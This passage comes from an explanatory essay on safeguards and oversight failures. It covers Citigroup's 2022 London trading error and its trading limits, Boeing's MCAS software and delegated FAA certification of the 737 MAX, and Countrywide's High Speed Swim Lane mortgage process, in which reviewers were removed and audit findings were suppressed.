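| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits block part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader overrides the soft warnings and sends the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
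| Algorithm begins selling | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |

A single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits and the rest concerned soft ones. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. A second window then correctly displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

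The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed the error on another screen and cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

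### What the hard and soft limits did

The hard limits automatically stopped 56% of the basket, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. This comparison is unusually direct because the same trader faced both on the same order. However, it is only one incident, and the hard limits also had a serious weakness.

The London desk's main hard limit capped each stock in a basket at $2 billion but did not cap the total. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each, more than ten times the size of the entire basket the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled every order. A hard limit based on a stock's usual daily trading volume would also have cancelled them all, but London applied one only to orders that bypassed its trading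 algorithms.

The controls that suspended $163 billion of orders during trading worked differently from both. They halted an order automatically and held it until a member of staff released it. This left room for human judgement without letting an order through when nobody was paying attention. The soft limits in the pop-up gave no such protection, because one click sent everything on.

Human monitoring added almost nothing that morning. The staff who normally watched for problems were on leave, and the team covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Software used by another monitoring team filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

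Frequent false alarms make soft limits easier to ignore, as hospitals have found with infusion pumps. In November 2020, a trader on the same London desk closed a similar pop-up, which correctly warned that the orders carried price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

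Soft limits are still useful, because a large order may be genuine and a hard limit set too low would block it. The client trade behind the May 2022 basket gave Citigroup an exposure of about $1.1 billion. New York's $4 billion limit would have allowed a trade of that size and blocked the mistaken order, which was more than 100 times the limit. A firm can set a hard limit well above its largest normal trades and use warnings for orders below it that might be mistakes.

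### Weaknesses Citigroup already knew about

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15% because markets had become more volatile. This was reasonable, since normal price movements could otherwise have halted genuine orders. But nobody reviewed the setting for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup returned the trigger to 5% within days.

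The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms generally about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders using a separate system for price quotes changed a size limit about 985 times without approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most were not attempts to trade more.

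In another incident, Citigroup asked its technology staff to switch off some duplicate checks in its order router in January 2021. A software bug also disabled the control meant to catch repeated orders. Four months later the router generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it, alerted this time by the exchange. As at Knight, a change to one part of a router had disabled a safeguard in another without anyone noticing.

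Neither regulator found that Citigroup had left out the basket limit to make more money, and the FCA classed the breaches as negligent or inadvertent. The firm had tried for a year to fill a vacancy on its monitoring desk, and the Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviews had identified. It is harder to explain why London went nine years without a control that New York already had in the same order system. Citigroup added the control in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error, which suggests technical difficulty was not the main obstacle.

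In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA on the case.

### The market access rule in 2026

The US market access rule still covers brokers' automated orders, and FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) includes it among brokers' obligations. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a different rule, Rule 611, which requires trading venues to guard against trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. The SEC argued that modern technology had made this protection unnecessary and that the protection added cost and complexity. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core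 Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists the market access rule among those the SEC would amend to remove references to the repealed provisions. Under those amendments, brokers would still have to block excessive or mistaken orders before they reach the market.

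## Boeing's MCAS flight software, 2011 to 2026: cost, schedule and delegated approval

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. If it did so in error, the pilots had seconds to recognise the fault and cut power to the motor the software controlled. MCAS acted on false data on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

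The main account of Boeing's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its language is often harsh, but it quotes Boeing's emails and test records at length and includes the company's replies. Its findings on the main technical faults agree with those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Indonesia's crash investigators and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries.

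### Why the 737 MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced a new competitor, the Airbus A320neo, which burned less fuel than existing aircraft of its size. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a model first approved in 1967. The 737 sits low, and the previous version's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground. To make room, Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher.

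The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to raise the nose further. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the control column also offered less resistance as the pilot pulled back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, requires a smooth response. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

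A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. When the reading passed a set value with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A sensor stuck at a high value could therefore set off MCAS in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but the false reading remained, so MCAS soon moved the stabilizer again. To stop this, they had to cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two other switches and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

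### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches. The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610 with another crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

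Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with no known technical faults. One of its sensors began giving false readings soon after take-off, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people.

Companies other than Boeing were responsible for some of the failures. The FAA later shut down the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and investigators rejected photographs that the mechanic had offered as proof of a proper repair. Lion Air also had a poor safety record. These problems help explain why the sensor was faulty and why the second crew lacked a warning, but not why one faulty sensor could bring down an aircraft whose captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

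### The price of simulator training

Pilots need training when they move to a new version of an aircraft. The FAA grades this training from Level A, for which reading a bulletin may be enough, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. For pilots who already flew the previous 737, Boeing wanted no more than Level B, which they could complete on a computer. This would save airlines the cost of simulator sessions.

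Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had also agreed to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The clause could make even a cheap safety feature expensive. Suppose a feature costs *f* per aircraft and raises the chance of a simulator requirement by *q*. Its expected cost on each Southwest aircraft is then

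*f* + *q* × $1 million.

If *f* is $20,000 and *q* is 10%, both invented figures, the feature costs $120,000 per aircraft, six times its price. The calculation leaves out other airlines, which might have bought fewer aircraft if their pilots had needed simulator training.

Boeing's records show that this concern affected how employees described MCAS. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, listed a change caused by MCAS among the risks to Level B training. A few weeks later, a group of employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer. According to the minutes, calling MCAS new could have a "greater certification and training impact". An entry in Boeing's compliance database gave cost as the reason: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost".

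In July 2014, while the FAA was still questioning the plan, Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, later persuaded at least one foreign airline not to use simulator training. He told a colleague in December 2017 that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

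Keeping two versions of an aircraft alike can also make flying safer, because pilots who switch between them have fewer differences to remember. But pilots need to know about any differences in how the versions behave in an emergency.

Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room, which the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, described as an "excitement generator". In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics. It later gave Teal restricted stock after the first flight in 2016, partly for meeting the schedule. None of this establishes that Boeing dropped a particular MCAS test for lack of time, but the company was rewarding keeping to the schedule while engineers were still changing the software.

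### One sensor and a stronger system

MCAS originally operated only at high speed, in conditions airline passengers almost never experience, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

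Boeing made the change for a technical reason, to meet the FAA's stall requirements, but it omitted the safeguard of a new safety assessment. Its engineers did not repeat their analysis of the effects of one or more parts failing, although the stronger system could do much more damage. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for the design, but no engineers reported to him directly, and he said he had relied on engineers' advice.

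The MAX already carried a second sensor, so Boeing could have made the software compare the two. Suppose each sensor has a one-in-100,000 chance of giving a false high reading on a flight. If MCAS activates only when both sensors read high, and their faults are independent, the chance of a false activation falls to one in 10 billion. The real benefit would be smaller, since a flock of birds or a maintenance error can damage both sensors, but a single faulty sensor could no longer trigger MCAS.

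Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabilizer movement | Once per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at a time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Use the cut-out switches |

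Another part of Boeing already had the control that the MAX lacked, as with Citigroup's basket limit in New York. Boeing therefore knew how to build it, but this does not show that anyone removed it to save money. Boeing accepted one sensor on the MAX because its hazard assessment did not rate an MCAS fault as dangerous enough to require a backup.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly worked against a test pilot's adjustments, the same engineer asked for a closer look. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor were faulty, a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer thought that a pilot might fight the system and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue. At a meeting on 22 June, staff decided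 that the possibility of a false reading did not require a redesign.

The emails about these questions give technical reasons for dismissing them and do not mention cost. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had believed crews could manage repeated activations using techniques they already knew. That belief made the remaining safeguards, which depended on the pilots, much more important.

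### Safeguards in the cockpit

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. He wrote that pilots would not notice MCAS and that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, or whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

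Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in 2019 that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and leave out details that would not help them. That principle is sound, since long manuals can bury important instructions, but the 2013 minutes recorded a different concern, the cost of certification and training. Southwest received a presentation about MCAS in 2014, before Boeing made the system stronger, but its pilots' union and the union at American Airlines said their members first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

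In 2013 Boeing managers also rejected a proposal to add synthetic airspeed to the MAX, because of the cost and because it might have required simulator training. The system, already used on the 787, calculates an aircraft's speed from other data so that pilots can compare it with the measured speed. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor also produced false speed and altitude readings. An independent estimate might have helped the pilots work out which instruments to trust, though it is impossible to know whether it would have saved them.

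Another safeguard, the "AOA Disagree" alert, was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert was standard on every MAX, but because of a software fault it worked only on planes with a separate display that airlines could buy as an option. More than 80% of the fleet lacked that display. Boeing blamed its supplier, although Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the fault.

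Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 but decided not to correct it until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger version of the aircraft. Staff prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. A manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

Boeing presumably saved work by combining the correction with another update, though its motive is less well documented than the delay. The FAA said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to provide it once it was part of the approved design. An alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have given the Lion Air crew or mechanics an earlier clue that a sensor had failed.

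### Four seconds or ten

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. This assumption supported the decision to use one sensor, because a fault that crews could respond to in time was hazardous but survivable. Without a timely response it was catastrophic, and FAA safety standards do not allow the failure of a single part to cause a catastrophe.

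Boeing had evidence against the assumption by late 2012. In simulator tests that year, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower rating, but it recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

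One slow response shows that a trained test pilot could react too late, even in conditions that were in some respects easier than those on the two flights. It is not enough to estimate how often airline pilots would do the same. The simulator did not reproduce the false speed readings and simultaneous alarms that a failed sensor could cause, and the test took place before Boeing strengthened MCAS. The NTSB later criticised Boeing for never testing how the combined alarms would affect pilots.

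The FAA shared responsibility for the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, because its guidance used similar times. The international review panel found no studies supporting the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents often take much longer. Boeing followed accepted practice, but it had a test result that should have made it doubt that practice.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

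The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers carry out some checks on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated approval. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives reviewed designs and documents for the FAA while remaining on the company's payroll.

Delegation is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but it is not an independent check because the reviewers' pay and careers depend on the company that wants approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

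By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, or 87%. It at first kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed approval of both to Boeing in the last months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 papers on particular issues during certification, none specifically about MCAS.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified important information that Boeing's representatives knew but apparently did not pass on:

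- One agreed in 2013 to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.
- At least four had access to the ten-second simulator result.
- The engineer who asked about single-sensor failure and repeated activation was a representative.
- One agreed to delay the correction of the disagree alert.

The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents containing the simulator result. A representative who followed the rules could therefore know about a serious hazard and not tell the regulator.

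Moving the work back inside the FAA would not have solved every problem, because FAA managers could still overrule specialists who were independent of Boeing. In a separate dispute over whether fragments from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, at least 18 FAA staff, most of them technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's design. Managers approved it anyway. Overruling specialists may sometimes be right, but the committee found that the managers had not persuasively answered the experts' concerns.

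### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with nose-down movements caused by a faulty sensor. The agency had named MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines three days later, after they asked for more information.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

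A lifetime estimate alone does not settle whether to ground a fleet for the few months a repair may take. If the 15 crashes occurred at an even rate over 45 years, there would be one every three years on average, and the chance of at least one in the three months after the analysis would be about 8%. The estimate for those months would have been lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet. The FAA could also hope its new instructions would help pilots respond.

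Even a chance well below 8% is very high for a modern airliner, and the plan again relied on pilots reacting quickly to a fault that had just killed 189 people. Within days of the estimate, Boeing told the FAA that it had never tested the combined effects of the failures that could trigger MCAS and had not repeated its safety analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. Someone with the authority to ground the fleet should have examined the estimate closely.

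In January 2019 Boeing was still trying to limit training on MCAS. It asked the FAA to require only Level A training, and argued that its reasons for leaving the system out of the manual remained valid. On 1 March the FAA warned that Level A training might not be enough. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened nine days later. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

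### What Boeing and the FAA said

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly told regulators and airlines about the system and had described it as new. In separate written answers to the committee, it said it had told regulators about the change that let MCAS work at lower speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the stronger version during test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided some of this information.

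The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether Boeing explained MCAS clearly enough to the right people. The international panel found that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS early on as a modification of Speed Trim that would rarely activate, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

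Teal told the committee that Boeing had followed the certification process and that the process had found the MAX safe. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information from Boeing but no breaches of FAA regulations. Both accounts may be accurate, which is why the committee called for changes to the certification system as well as criticising the people who used it.

The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, went further in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blaming pressure to "deliver profits for Wall Street". The evidence of commercial motives is strongest for training, the description of MCAS and synthetic airspeed, because cost appears in Boeing's own records. It is weaker for the single sensor and the reaction time, where engineers seem to have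 believed that pilots would cope. The committee said it was difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgement when it left out the manual entries and did not disclose test data.

### The 2020 law and the dispute over cockpit alerts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and to include relevant test results. It bars the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and their managers are prohibited from interfering with that work.

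Those provisions address the main gaps in the MCAS case, but the manufacturer still pays the representatives. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had reduced opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The law also required any new airliner design approved from late December 2022 to have a modern cockpit alerting system, which displays faults together and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Most airliners have one, but the 737 was Boeing's only airliner family without it. The FAA had exempted the MAX after accepting Boeing's argument that the system would be impractical and too expensive.

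Two new versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were going to miss the deadline. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same cockpit across the MAX family, and warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an exemption. Congress granted the exemption days before the deadline, but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. It also required airlines to add these features to MAX aircraft already in service. The exemption protected Boeing's sales, but unlike the earlier one, it added safeguards against the kind of failure that had caused the crashes.

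### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that set pilot training requirements. Prosecutors agreed to postpone the case, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors separately accused Forkner of concealing the stronger MCAS from the FAA after learning about it in 2016, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

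The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal that December. Prosecutors then reached a new agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. The judge dismissed the case at their request in November 2025 but said the new agreement failed to hold Boeing accountable.

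### Boeing's approval authority in 2026

Boeing has regained the authority to make the final safety check on each 737 MAX and 787 before delivery. The FAA took over these checks for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks, and their inspectors issued similar findings, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could do all the checks from the following week. FAA inspectors would still oversee Boeing's factories and have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

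Alternating the checks let the FAA compare Boeing's delegated inspections directly with its own. The test was limited because Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison. These inspections check whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so they would not have revealed the flaw in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. Boeing's employees still do some design approval work for the FAA, under an authorisation that the agency renewed for three years in 2025.

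## Countrywide's fast mortgage process, 2007 to 2008: removing reviewers from automated lending

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from American lenders, bought too many loans to examine each one. They relied on the lenders' checks, much as the FAA relied on Boeing. Countrywide was one of the biggest sellers. In August 2007, one of its divisions began using software and entry-level staff instead of trained underwriters to check and approve mortgages. Countrywide kept selling the loans with the same promise of quality.

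Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that the US government brought in 2012. A jury found that Countrywide had committed fraud. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, reviewed the evidence in his *Memorandum Order* (2015) and refused to overturn the verdict, but an appeals court reversed it in 2016 on a point of law. The court papers describe in unusual detail what managers knew, but the jury never heard some evidence that might have helped the defence.

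### Selling loans on a promise

A lender that sells a mortgage gets its money back at once and can lend it again. If the borrower later stops paying, the buyer bears the loss. To protect themselves, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to promise by contract that every loan was "investment quality". Countrywide's manual, quoted in the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015), defined this as a loan that was made to a borrower who could be expected to pay on time, was adequately secured by the property, and followed the company's lending rules.

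After buying the loans, the two companies reviewed only a limited number of them. If they found one that broke the promise, they could make Countrywide buy it back.

This gave Countrywide a share of the loss, but only on defects that somebody found. If buyers caught one bad loan in five, Countrywide would bear about a fifth of the harm. In the opening section's example, that raises the threshold for refusing a case from 10% to 50%. Any refund would also come long after the sale, when the employees who approved the loan had already collected their bonuses.

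### The High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide's Full Spectrum Lending division had specialised in subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with a higher risk of default. When that market collapsed in 2007, Countrywide moved the division into safer, prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were both tightening their requirements. In August the president of Countrywide Home Loans told all employees that success depended on "rigorous underwriting discipline". That month the division launched the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, also known as the Hustle.

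Automated underwriting software estimates the risk of a loan from details such as the borrower's income, debts and credit history. If Countrywide's program, CLUES, calculated that the risk was acceptable, it returned an "Accept" with conditions that staff had to clear before the loan could go ahead. The software could only use the details it was given, so a correct calculation could still result in a bad loan if someone had typed in the wrong income or the borrower had lied about it.

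| Step | Earlier process for prime loans | High Speed Swim Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's details | Loan processor | Loan processor |
| Estimate the risk | CLUES | CLUES |
| Check the details after an "Accept" | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Clear the conditions | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Approve the loan for closing | Underwriter | The same loan processor |

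Loan processors, some of them called loan specialists, still handled every file, but a second person no longer checked their work. They checked the details they had entered themselves, and they worked for the operations side of the business, which was responsible for getting loans out quickly. HSSL could weaken this check without changing the criteria for granting a loan, because it removed the employee who made sure that borrowers met them.

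Some of the work required judgement. On a stated-income loan, the borrower declares an income without documenting it, and the lender has to decide whether the figure is plausible for the borrower's job. The government said the division let loan specialists make such decisions before they had completed basic underwriter training. The division later trained them to review files, but relaxed the requirements because too few passed.

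The division also changed how it paid loan processors, who had previously lost pay if reviewers gave their work a poor quality score. Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, suspended that penalty, and from 1 August 2007 staff could earn bonuses for speed and for the number of loans they funded. Each specialist had a target of 30 loans a month. The division later cut base pay so that earnings depended more on bonuses, and ran contests such as "On Fire February". Employees could therefore earn more by approving a doubtful loan than by holding it back for checking, which could make them miss the target.

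It was reasonable for Countrywide to try a faster process for simple applications. Borrowers benefit from quick decisions, and a full review adds little if the software and data are reliable. Countrywide also sensibly began with a pilot. But according to the government, the pilot's designers set out to test only speed and the number of loans funded. Other employees measured quality, and managers expanded the process despite their results.

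### What the reviewers found

Two groups reviewed the loans. A quality assurance team inside Mairone's division examined them before Countrywide paid out the money, when mistakes could still be corrected. Quality control, a separate corporate department, was closer to an independent check, but it audited only a selection of the loans, after the borrowers had received the money.

| Period | Result | What it measures |
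|---|---|---|
| After the pilot, 2007 | 41% | Pilot loans that quality assurance rated high risk |
| Autumn 2007, after the full rollout | Over 80% | HSSL loans that quality assurance rated high risk |
| During the programme | 5% | Errors behind the high-risk ratings that staff corrected before funding |
| January to March 2008 | About 30% | The division's loans, including some from outside HSSL, that corporate auditors rated "severely unsatisfactory" |
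| Prepared for the 2013 trial | 42.8% | HSSL loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that the government's experts judged materially defective |

These are Rakoff's figures. The government's brief puts the defect rate in the autumn of 2007 above 90%.

A high-risk rating meant that a loan had a serious problem that could make it ineligible for sale if nobody fixed it. A missing document might earn that rating, and the loan might be sound once the document arrived. A high-risk rate of 80% before funding would have shown that the review team was doing its job if staff had then corrected most of the errors, but they corrected only 5%.

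A rating of "severely unsatisfactory" was more serious and meant that the auditors considered a loan ineligible for sale to investors. The government said the rate was more than twice that of Countrywide's other divisions. The experts' 42.8% figure came from a random sample of HSSL loans, which an experienced underwriter reviewed years later for the lawsuit.

If the quality assurance and expert figures describe similar loans, the first review flagged many acceptable ones. It flagged more than 80 of every 100 loans, but the experts found only about 43 materially defective, so at least 37 of the flagged loans were acceptable. A flag was therefore weak evidence that a particular loan was defective, but the high rate of flags was still a good reason to examine the process more closely.

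A borrower may repay a loan that broke the rules, so none of these percentages is a default rate. A government economist calculated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid about $5 billion for HSSL loans, and that borrowers still owed $864 million on the loans that defaulted, about 17% of the price. Any money the two companies recovered by selling the homes would have reduced their final loss.

### What happened to the warnings

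During the planning of HSSL, subordinates told Mairone that replacing underwriters with loan specialists would produce many severely unsatisfactory loans. Another group that Mairone led had already set quotas for loan processors and let them clear their own files, and employees had complained that the pressure drove some processors to clear conditions fraudulently. HSSL used a similar design and many of the same people.

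Edward O'Donnell, a division executive who later brought the lawsuit, forwarded a complaint that the company seemed ready to "just fund everything and worry about it later". Mairone replied, "sounds like it may work". After the pilot, she received the report that rated 41% of the loans high risk, and she pressed to expand HSSL. The division extended it to more offices and to riskier products, including stated-income loans.

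In November 2007, lending fell short of the division's projections, and its president, Greg Lumsden, told managers to "eliminate distractions". When the chief credit officer, Cliff Kitashima, suggested that the review teams help develop corrections, Lumsden warned that if the division missed its budgeted volume, "we will not have to worry about QC and QA". Mairone told a manager how much lending the division needed to break even.

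On 29 November, with Lumsden's and Kitashima's approval, Mairone ordered several changes:

- Both review teams would send their reports only to her.
- Loan specialists would no longer hear about their errors.
- Reviewers would stop visiting offices to coach staff.
- Specialists would no longer have to complete checklists for underwriting tasks.
- The suspension of the pay penalty would continue.

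JPMorgan's risk managers dismissed measurements they did not believe, but the reports kept circulating. Countrywide's managers went further by keeping the results from the specialists, who could have corrected their own mistakes, and from most of the colleagues who might have objected.

In March 2008 Lumsden complained that the division was not fighting the corporate auditors' findings hard enough. He told O'Donnell to assign more staff to the task, and the division offered employees rewards for getting findings overturned. Challenging an audit can be legitimate, because auditors make mistakes, but the division offered no reward for confirming that a loan was bad. Mairone also had O'Donnell remove the review results from a presentation on loan quality to Countrywide's executives.

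Countrywide's contracts required it to report defective loans to the buyers. According to the government, it reported six from HSSL. The programme ended in May 2008.

### The defence

Mairone's lawyers, Rosenkranz, Orenstein and colleagues (2015), argued in *Reply Brief for Defendant-Appellant Rebecca Mairone* that she had not acted alone. They pointed out that the government sued no other individual, although many employees had agreed on the process, the pay changes and the November order, and that it had never suggested she gained personally. Rakoff also found that Lumsden and Kitashima had supported many of the practices, so the two sides largely agreed that the decisions were collective.

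The defendants responded to the high-risk ratings mainly by arguing that quality assurance caught procedural faults, not bad loans. They said only the corporate audits, completed after funding, measured loan quality. The number of false alarms partly supports this argument. Rakoff replied that underwriting mistakes affect loan quality, as a Freddie Mac employee had testified. Mairone had also admitted that some of the quality assurance findings, such as those on property appraisals, concerned loan quality. The corporate audits also found serious defects.

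It is harder to tell whether HSSL made the loans worse. Bank of America, which had bought Countrywide, argued in its *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants* (2015) that no buyer expected every loan to meet the standard. Witnesses from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had testified that their own reviews found material defects in 18% to 25% of all the loans they bought. The government's figure of 42.8% is about twice that, but its expert may have applied the standard more strictly than the buyers did.

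The best way to remove that uncertainty is for one reviewer to judge both kinds of loan. The government's experts had started to do this by reviewing Countrywide loans made outside HSSL. Their statistician, Charles Cowan, told Rakoff without the jury present that he had stopped the work partly because "we hadn't found a difference". He expected that finishing it would only show a higher defect rate in the other loans. Rakoff did not let the defence present this comparison to the jury or question Cowan about it in front of them. He also excluded two managers who would have testified that they considered the process sound.

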